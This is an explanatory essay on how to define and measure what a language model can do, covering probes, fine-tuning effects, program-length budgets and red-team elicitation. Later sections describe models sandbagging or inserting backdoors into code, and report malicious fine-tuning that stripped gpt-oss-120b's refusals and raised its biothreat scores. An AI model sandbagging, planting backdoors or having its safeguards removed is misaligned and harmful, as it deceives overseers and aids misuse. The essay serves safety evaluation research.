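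The idea comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. For example, people lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, and linguists usually blame limited working memory rather than ignorance of grammar. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects that the distinction doesn't apply to current language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle such nested sentences. But a model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a pretrained model that can't answer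 a psychological test in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right ending than to the others.

### Counting letters

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, by Jain, Kirk and colleagues, defines capabilities in terms of these states. An input x has one part that identifies the task, such as counting the a's, and another part, x_d, that holds the data, such as a string of letters. If f gives the correct answer, the definition is roughly:

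A model M has the capability if, for every input x that asks for the task, there is a layer l at which Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d).

Read_l is a linear readout, which multiplies the numbers in the hidden state by fixed weights and adds them up. The layer doesn't have to be the last one, so a model can have the capability and still output something else. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealized because it requires a correct answer every time. The definition also applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in eight bits.

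They tested small models whose capabilities they knew. They made some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a model's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model learned to count a's, b's and c's, and fine-tuning then taught it to count only b's. In some versions, every string in the fine-tuning data had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

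Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining seemed to learn this shortcut, since they then did well only on strings with the extra b. They also stopped giving the number of a's when asked. But in gently fine-tuned models, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored most of that skill. A linear readout could also still recover the number of a's from the hidden states. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had left the old computation in place and added a thin "wrapper".

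They also tried "reverse fine-tuning", which trains the model on its original task again. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered the ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000 steps, while models that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 to learn to count a's. Quick recovery is good evidence that the computation had survived, but the difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is much weaker evidence. The result also depended on fine-tuning with small adjustments to the weights. When each adjustment was ten times larger, the number of a's became harder to read from some models.

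A second experiment used models that write simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this second round of training, two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps, they had reached 44% and 56%, compared with 31% for the model pretrained without twists. By 3,000 steps, this lead had disappeared.

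### Larger models

Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "rarely alters" a model's underlying capabilities. Later work on larger models supports this for only some kinds of training.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Attention heads are the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight of these heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. These heads were already present after pretraining. Most of the pretrained models followed hints in plain text but not in chat format, where they rarely answered correctly. Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made it follow hints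 in chat at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. This fits the wrapper account well, though the same heads mattered much less outside multiple-choice questions.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions trained to reason at length. Some were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, and others by distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The researchers then built hybrids in which the pretrained model writes the text and steering pushes it toward one of 5 to 15 reasoning behaviors, such as checking a result. The reasoning model's hidden states determine when to steer and toward which behavior.

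They measured the performance gap recovered, the share of the difference between the pretrained and trained models' scores that the hybrid closed. On 500 competition math problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% and its reinforcement-learning version scored 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering about 60% of the gap. A distilled version scored 97.5%, but its hybrid scored only 66.4%, recovering about 15% of the gap. Across all models and tests, the hybrids recovered an average of roughly 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. Every model had the same limit on answer length, and steering in random directions lowered the scores.

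Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviors it already has, while distillation adds or changes them. This casts doubt on the s1 and LIMO teams' belief that they had drawn out an existing ability by fine-tuning on solutions from stronger models. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to find the right steering directions for the distilled models, and fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples may work differently.

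Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar pattern in attention heads. About two-thirds of the heads active in the original model stayed active after distillation, and many new ones joined them. Reinforcement learning changed fewer heads. It is less clear whether the new heads improved the reasoning. Disabling some of them lowered a small distilled model's score on AIME24 from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, but raised a larger model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for reasoning "globally reorganizes" how hidden states develop as a model works through a problem. The wrapper description therefore seems to fit some fine-tuning, but not fine-tuning in general.

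### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers often look for a capability inside a model by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the model's hidden states. *XCOMPS* (2025) describes probing as "a direct measure of competence". But a probe learns from labeled examples, so its success may reflect that training rather than what the model had already computed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

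| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech almost equally well, but the 1,000-unit network predicts random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a version of this random-label check to probes on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

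In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the idea that a probe should be simple. They argued that the most accurate probe is the best one for measuring how much information the hidden states hold about parts of speech, and that there is "no difference" between learning the task and finding it in the hidden states. But a model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself, and by this standard the model has contributed nothing. They accepted this and concluded that researchers need to define how easy the information is to extract.

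### The budget again

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give such a definition. They start with a family V of allowed predictors. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average error that any predictor in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the predictor doesn't see X. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

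I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary measure of shared information that Pimentel and colleagues used. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything in the original, but a reader who can't break the code can't use it. Decrypting the message makes the information usable. Similarly, a language model can turn a sentence into hidden states from which even a linear probe can read the answer.

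The family V plays the same role as the modification budget in a reachability definition. Enlarging V never worsens the best prediction from the hidden states, just as enlarging the budget never removes capabilities. If V has no limit, the model gets credit for anything that someone could work out from its input. Jain and colleagues limit V to linear readouts, which is sensible, but other limits are possible. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe for a yes-or-no question has only 4,097 trained parameters, so a supporter of reachability definitions could count the probe as one more small change to the model.

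Changing the hidden states and watching what happens doesn't avoid the problem either. One such method matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to a network's hidden states, then swaps the values of those states to test whether the network carries out the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any network perfectly if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights.

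### What a model can state about a request

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared linear probes with models' written answers for classifying what a user's request would require: outside information, some calculation or reasoning, or an action such as booking a flight. They trained the probes on 1,600 labeled requests, using the hidden states just before the model began its reply, and tested them on 920 others. They also prompted the models to classify the same requests in words, after four examples.

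Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, while the models' own statements were right for only 54% to 69%. Classifiers that used only the text scored 83% to 86%, which suggests that much of the task can be learned from the wording. On requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gives the number in stock, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text-only classifiers 36% to 39%. This larger gap is better evidence that the hidden states contain useful information.

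The probes had 1,600 labeled examples and the prompts had four, so the gap between the probes and the statements doesn't show that the models were unable to express what they knew. Fine-tuning the models to state the labels with the same 1,600 examples would be a fairer comparison. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might close the gap, and they did not test whether the models use the information the probes detected when they choose a tool. Recognizing that a request involves booking a flight is also a different capability from booking the flight.

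### Five attention heads

Another way to look for a capability is to disable part of the model and see which tasks the model gets worse at. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with attention heads in six Llama and Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and picking out five by disabling them one at a time took 5,120 tests. They instead disabled random groups of heads and used a statistical method to estimate how much each head contributed, which took as few as 100 tests.

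Disabling the five attention heads that mattered most for school math problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 40.6 percentage points and Qwen-2.5-7B's by 60.5. Each model's average on four general tests fell by about one point. Disabling the heads that the method found with word problems also lowered Llama's score on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. Two of these heads accounted for most of the drop on word problems, and earlier research had found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

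This is strong evidence that the models rely on these heads for arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the heads do the arithmetic alone. When Bair and colleagues kept the math heads and disabled most of the others, the model did poorly. A large drop after disabling a head can also have a more general cause. Disabling one head near the start of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its math score by 81.3 points, but it also lowered its coding score by 63.4 points and often made the model repeat itself.

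The method worked less well for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In two smaller Llama models, disabling a single head reduced scores on these subjects to about 25%, the level of guessing, but it did the same to MMLU exam scores. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles multiple-choice knowledge questions of any kind, so the models may have kept the hazardous knowledge and lost only the ability to answer multiple-choice questions about it. In Llama-3.1-8B, no method they tried greatly reduced scores on the hazardous subjects.

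## The case for stating how large a change is needed

A yes or no can't adequately describe whether a model has a capability if it scores 60% after fine-tuning on 50 examples and 90% after 50,000. Researchers can instead publish an elicitation curve, which plots performance on a task against the size of the change made to the model or its prompt. Readers can then look up the score for a given size of change, or the size of change needed for a given score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot such curves with every change measured in bits, so that prompts, training examples and adapters all go on the same axis.

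### Task complexity

Their definition starts with a task T, which consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S. In school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and S gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs:

score_T(P) = E_{x∼p}[S(x, P(x))]

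The complexity of the task at level δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of school math problems, it would have to include everything it needs to read English, plan a solution and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a particular string. Vergara-Browne and colleagues added the distribution and the level δ because a task can have infinitely many inputs, and a program can be useful without getting all of them right.

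Next, they let the program use a model's weights, θ, for free:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

If the model is good at math, the program may need to do little more than load it and pass on the question. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

This can't be negative, apart from a small constant, because a program can ignore the model. It also can't be much more than the length of the compressed weights, because a self-contained program could include a copy of them.

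A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. This is the general form of a reachability definition, with the modification budget b measured in bits.

Nearly any model could learn a made-up person's telephone number from one example. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to write down, so every model is adaptable to reciting it with a tiny budget. But the number takes 33 bits without a model too, so by the information measure, the model holds no information about it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore restrict the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, to complex tasks. In their version, many tasks of practical interest have high complexity C(T_δ), but a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them with a relatively small b and a relatively high δ.

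### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

In the experiments, a program is a Python script together with any files it needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds. The first contains a prompt and puts it before every question. The second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering any questions. The third contains an adapter's trained weights.

Arithmetic coding compresses the prompts and examples using the model's own probabilities. A token to which the model gave probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes few bits, and the same examples may take fewer with a better model. In most of the adapters, each weight counts as 16 bits. The adapter described earlier for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, with 65,536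 numbers, would take about a million bits.

They tried many settings of each method and kept the programs that no other program beat on both length and score. The shortest of these were mostly prompts, the medium-length ones mostly contained training examples, and the longest contained adapters. On this account, people who cite small datasets, small adapters or good prompts as evidence that adaptation is superficial have found different parts of the same curve of score against program length.

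### Short programs and high scores

The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, when the program added nothing to the question. A 545-byte program raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, about 280 times as long, raised it to 78.4%, which is 6.2 points higher.

Whether a budget of 4,358 bits is enough depends on the required score:

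| Required score δ | 4,358 bits | 151 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Enough | Enough |
| 75% | Not shown to be enough | Enough |
| 90% | Not shown to be enough | Not shown to be enough |

Even much longer programs did not score substantially above 78.4%.

A short program of 3,992 bits also raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French, from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

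Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models of the same design at different stages of training. The best score they could get from Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. On a test of following instructions, such as writing only in lowercase, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. Pretraining therefore made high scores possible, but reaching them could still take a long program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score, which is slightly more than the 48 billion or so bits that its own weights take up at 16 bits each.

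Post-training, the further training that developers do before release, greatly reduced the program length needed for high scores. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on the instruction test. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little to either score. One would expect this if developers had already made most of the useful changes. But the post-training data included training examples for both tests, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain the drop.

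### Counting prompt vectors

In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby measures the size of a change by the number of tuned tokens in a soft prompt. His conditional distance is the smallest number n that brings the model's loss, its average prediction error, down to a threshold T:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Here M is the model, D is the distribution of training data for the task, and L is the loss with n tuned tokens. Nordby calls the behavior "natural" to the model if one token is enough. If no number of tokens is enough, it may be impossible to produce the behavior through the model's input.

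These are his losses for the smallest model he tested, which has 70 million parameters:

| Tuned tokens | Repeating a one-token string | Repeating a nine-token string | Predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.11 |
| 256 | Not tested | Not tested | 1.01 |
| 512 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.994 |
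| 1,024 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.995 |

With a loss threshold of 1, the distance among the sizes tested is 4 for the short string, 64 for the long one and 512 for chess, which is the order most people would expect. With a threshold of 2, the distances are 1, 16 and 1, which ranks chess as easy as repeating one token and easier than repeating nine. This ranking clearly doesn't reflect difficulty, because a loss of 2 means something different in each task. Even the best chess predictor, a larger model with 1,024 tuned tokens, struggled to produce legal moves.

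Nordby had no obvious thresholds for these tasks, so he mostly looked for the point at which another token stops helping, which he calls conditional saturation. For the small model on chess, this was around 512 tokens. He suggests that the model had no significant ability to play chess, only some mechanisms that the prompt could use for surface features such as the format of a move. The number of tokens is informative only alongside the quality of the result, because a task can also saturate early when the model is very bad at it.

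### Presence is easier to show than absence

A working program proves that C(T_δ | θ) is at most that program's length, subject to the uncertainty of measuring a score on a finite test. However many attempts to find a shorter program fail, one may still exist, and failed prompts and fine-tuning runs are equally inconclusive.

For program length, the difficulty is partly mathematical. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives the standard proof that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a string) of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least m bits. This second program would need little more than the first program and the number m, so for a large enough m it would be much shorter than m bits. That is a contradiction, because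 no program shorter than m bits can print a string with a complexity of at least m bits.

One can approximate a string's Kolmogorov complexity from above by running all the candidate programs for longer and longer and recording the shortest that has produced the string so far. The record eventually reaches the true value, but some programs never finish, and nobody can tell in general whether a shorter program that is still running will produce the string. No computable method approaches the value from below. Kolmogorov complexity is a special case of task complexity, so task complexity has the same problem.

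A limit on running time would remove the mathematical obstacle, since a tester could stop every program at the limit, but it wouldn't help much in practice. There are about 10^1,312 possible programs of 4,358 bits, and testers will only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

A measured curve can be far below the best achievable score. Starting from random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% after training on math problems, but that is only the best result from one set of training methods. The definition also allows a program that contains the trained model's weights and writes them over the random ones, which would give 67.6%. At 16 bits per weight, this program would be about as long as any other that stores a full set of retrained weights.

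When very few parameters are trained, results also depend on the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced an adapter in which a few trained numbers, multiplied by fixed random matrices, shift many of a model's weights together. The paper tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning on example solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%, respectively. A tester who tried only supervised fine-tuning would have underestimated what such a small adapter could do.

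The 15-point gain may partly reflect the test setup, since Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88.2% for the same unmodified model in a different evaluation. The gap between the two training methods is better evidence. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to search for programs, so shorter programs may well exist.

Their adapter lengths may also be too high. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that adapters trained on random sequences stored about 2 bits per trained weight in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That figure is a lower bound, but if the true capacity is close to it, recording an adapter at 16 bits per weight uses far more bits than necessary. On the other hand, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried combining training examples with a few trained weights in one program, and this didn't improve the curve. They note that the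 curve may be close to the best possible, or their combination may have been a poor one.

A tester can be nearly certain that a model doesn't know random data generated after it was finished. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard counting argument that there are too few short programs for most long strings to have one. Suppose someone draws 100 random ten-digit telephone numbers after a model is finished. The list takes about 3,322 bits, and fewer than one in a million such lists could be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter, even if the program can use the model. The model therefore almost certainly doesn't know the numbers. This argument depends on the numbers being random, and nobody has a comparable one for chemistry or programming.

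### Free libraries and unlimited time

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that changing the language changes task complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every task, but this constant can be large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that one can give any single string almost any complexity by designing a language for it, for example one in which a very short command stands for a long program.

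Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and count all of its libraries as part of the language. A script can therefore load a model, fine-tune it and decompress text by calling library code that doesn't count toward the script's length. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by putting the whole program in a library, but say they did not. The most specialized library they used compresses text with a language model.

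This hardly matters for the 151-kilobyte program, but it matters more for the 4,358-bit one, because the scripts alone were between 2,080 and 8,376 bits long. At least 48% of that program was therefore ordinary code for running the model, and a different choice of libraries could easily have doubled or halved the total. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) describes the choice of language as especially troublesome for strings shorter than a few hundred or a few thousand bits. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up only 208 bits, but a script that generates the random matrices and applies them would be many times longer. A difference of a few hundred bits is too small a basis for comparing two models, but the libraries can't explain a fall from 5 million bits to 10,000, especially as both measurements used the same ones.

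Task complexity also doesn't limit how long a program may run. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned only from the rules and its own play. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so measured by program length alone, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although it plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues propose instead to measure what an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

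The same example shows that every language model is adaptable to superhuman play with a modest budget, because the program can ignore the model and train a game player from scratch. The information measure gives a sensible result here, since the task is equally simple without the model. But nobody can measure C(T_δ) for school math, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues have to assume that it is high. The assumption would be false if a short program could learn school math from scratch by running for a million years. Limiting the running time would rule out such programs and bring the measure closer to what people usually mean by a difficult task.

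### Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Vergara-Browne and colleagues developed these definitions partly to answer critics of the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned several pretrained models on increasing numbers of examples. Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and 46.5% after 1,000 math examples. This result alone is a weak objection to the hypothesis, because 1,000 examples is still a small number.

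Raghavendra and colleagues' analysis of mistakes is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. They had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew, and they tracked the total number of mistakes most closely. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar division in a 1-billion-parameter model, where a little supervised fine-tuning taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

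Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-training draws out what a pretrained model already has. He compares the pretrained model to the chassis of a racing car, which a good team can keep all season while making the car much faster. In one of his examples, researchers raised a small model's average score on a set of tests from 35 to 48 by updating only its post-training. But he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because a few thousand examples can change a model's style and improve some scores without producing harder capabilities.

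Lambert also points to the growing amount of computation used for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of chip time for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours it used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experiment on reinforcement learning methods could take 10,000 to 100,000 hours. He expects that only lighter post-training will still be limited to drawing out abilities the model already has.

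Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that both critics take the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few examples. Their version doesn't require this, because it includes the performance level δ. A model may reach 72% with a very short program and need far more information to reach 90%. They couldn't get Olmo3-32B much above 78.4%, which they take as a sign that the final gains may require much more information.

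This answers the evidence about examples well, but it weakens the hypothesis. The new version sets no maximum for b or minimum for δ, so it is hard to think of a curve that would refute it. A training run can also use a great deal of computation and still produce a change that takes few bits to describe. Morris and colleagues had their model write about 90,000 solutions to find 13 numbers. Lambert's figures are therefore compatible with short programs, but they are a reason to doubt that program length captures everything people mean by "superficial".

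Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, count a change to a model as superficial if it affects only the output layer, the last step, which turns a hidden state into scores for the next token. For each of two pretrained LLaMA2 models, they trained only a new output layer to imitate the model's chat version. On the safety test, this removed all the harmful answers that the chat versions avoided. It recovered an average of 78% of the chat versions' gain in truthfulness but only 58% of their gain in math. In one math problem, a model with the new layer set out every step correctly but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

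Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this method on Olmo3-7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. An output layer is large, with about 131 million weights in LLaMA2-7B, or 260 megabytes at 16 bits each. They also see no reason why a superficial change must be in the last layer. That seems right if the question is how much information the change contains. But Chen, Perin and colleagues wanted to know whether post-training alters the model's deeper processing. A very short program can do that too, since the 13 trained numbers shifted weights throughout the model. The size and depth of a change are therefore separate questions, and the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

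*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defends a stronger claim than either version of the hypothesis, namely that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model did not acquire in pretraining. This is true by definition if "elicit" means drawing out what is already there. But if the claim is that post-training can never make a model good at something new, it is false at large budgets, because enough training data or enough new weights can supply what was missing.

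### Whether a decision needs a number

Vergara-Browne and colleagues name no single b and δ, but this often does no harm when comparing models. If one model scores higher than another at every budget, it is the more capable of the two on that task. A budget has to be chosen only if the models' curves of score against budget cross.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights might learn from the curve that 5,000 bits bring the model to 40% on a dangerous task and that a megabyte brings it to 70%. The developer still has to decide which of these scores would be harmful and whether anyone is likely to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the information measure. If I(T_δ; θ) is low for a dangerous task, publishing the weights doesn't make the task easier. However, "low" also needs a threshold, and the measure requires C(T_δ), which they say they can't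 estimate well. Subtracting one upper bound from another could give a result that is either too high or too low.

Bits are also an odd unit for this decision. Anyone who can download a model with 7 billion parameters can download another 151 kilobytes, or even 6 gigabytes, so the length of the program won't stop them. They might lack the resources to find the program, but task complexity doesn't measure how much that takes.

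## The case for setting the limit by who might make the change

Some researchers and companies set the modification budget by who might want to change a model, and how much money, skill and data those people have. The length of a program that changes a model doesn't show who could find it. With the made-up model described earlier, someone who can only type into a chat window can get a score of 8%, a hobbyist who downloads the weights and writes 50 examples can get 60%, and a well-funded group that can collect 50,000 examples can get 90%.

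In the notation used earlier, the best score that an actor A could get from a model M is:

S(M, A) = max { score_T(a(M)) : A could find and make the change a }

Unlike the general form of a reachability definition, this version leaves out changes that the actor would never find.

### What people could make of a model, and what could set it off

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get out of a model by fine-tuning it, prompting it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst a model might do on inputs that arise in ordinary use but weren't covered in testing.

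To estimate what attackers could do, a developer hires a red team, a group of people who play the attackers. The estimate is safe if the red team is at least as capable as the real attackers, which depends mostly on how much labor and skill each group has. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and each contractor would probably be more skilled.

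For the other purpose, the developer uses a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in for the model. Suppose a company uses a model to write its software and fears that the model will insert backdoors, hidden flaws that let an intruder in. Something in the company's code might trigger behavior that never appeared in the tests, perhaps because the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. Nobody will fine-tune the model while it works, but the testers fine-tune a copy to insert backdoors as well as it can and treat its score as an estimate of what the original might do.

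The two purposes need different fine-tuning budgets. When the worry is misuse, the budget should match what an attacker could spend. It doesn't matter whether the fine-tuning draws out a skill or teaches a new one, because the attacker ends up with the same model either way. When the worry is the model's own behavior, the fine-tuning has to be strong enough to overcome any sandbagging, but too much of it will cause a false alarm. Clymer thinks that one could probably train even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to behave harmfully whenever its prompt mentions the year 2024. This would show that GPT-2 can learn the behavior, but it would be no evidence that the released model already had it. A developer who publishes a model and also uses it internally might reasonably allow a million dollars of fine-tuning when testing for misuse and a few hundred examples when testing the model's own behavior.

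### Models that anyone can download

A red team as capable as this year's attackers may be less capable than next year's. But if a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests as fine-tuning methods improve, and tighten the safeguards if the results get worse. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that biological and cyber misuse of such models is relatively low-stakes, because the developer can withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing and would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened.

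Nobody can withdraw published weights. Anyone who keeps a copy can apply techniques discovered later, so the developer has to consider what the whole research community might find, and Clymer doubts that any red team could substitute for that community. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models "sometimes long after initial release".

Clymer also points out that attackers learn about new methods largely from published research, which a red team can read too. A red team that keeps working can therefore keep up with lone terrorists, even if it can't keep up with the entire field. This is much less reassuring for a published model than for one on the developer's servers, because a test two years after release can reveal a danger but can't remove it. Before publishing a model, the developer has to forecast how far fine-tuning will improve, or allow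 a margin for it.

### OpenAI's test of its own open model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out what an attacker could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this a flawed test because a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first. They therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning.

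OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect relevant data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers themselves used OpenAI's best internal methods.

A seven-figure budget can be anywhere from $1 million to just under $10 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, more than three times what DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning of R1. An attacker with $6 million could buy as many hours as DeepSeek used for pretraining and reinforcement learning together. So at the upper end, the main obstacle to training a model from scratch may be the attacker's assumed lack of expertise rather than a lack of money.

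After a further round of training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on a general science test. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, human experts scored roughly 20%, and the fine-tuned model did better than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater skill. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training had aimed at this weakness.

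OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a model it offered only through its own services and had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. On the four main biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Other open models had already come close to the original gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

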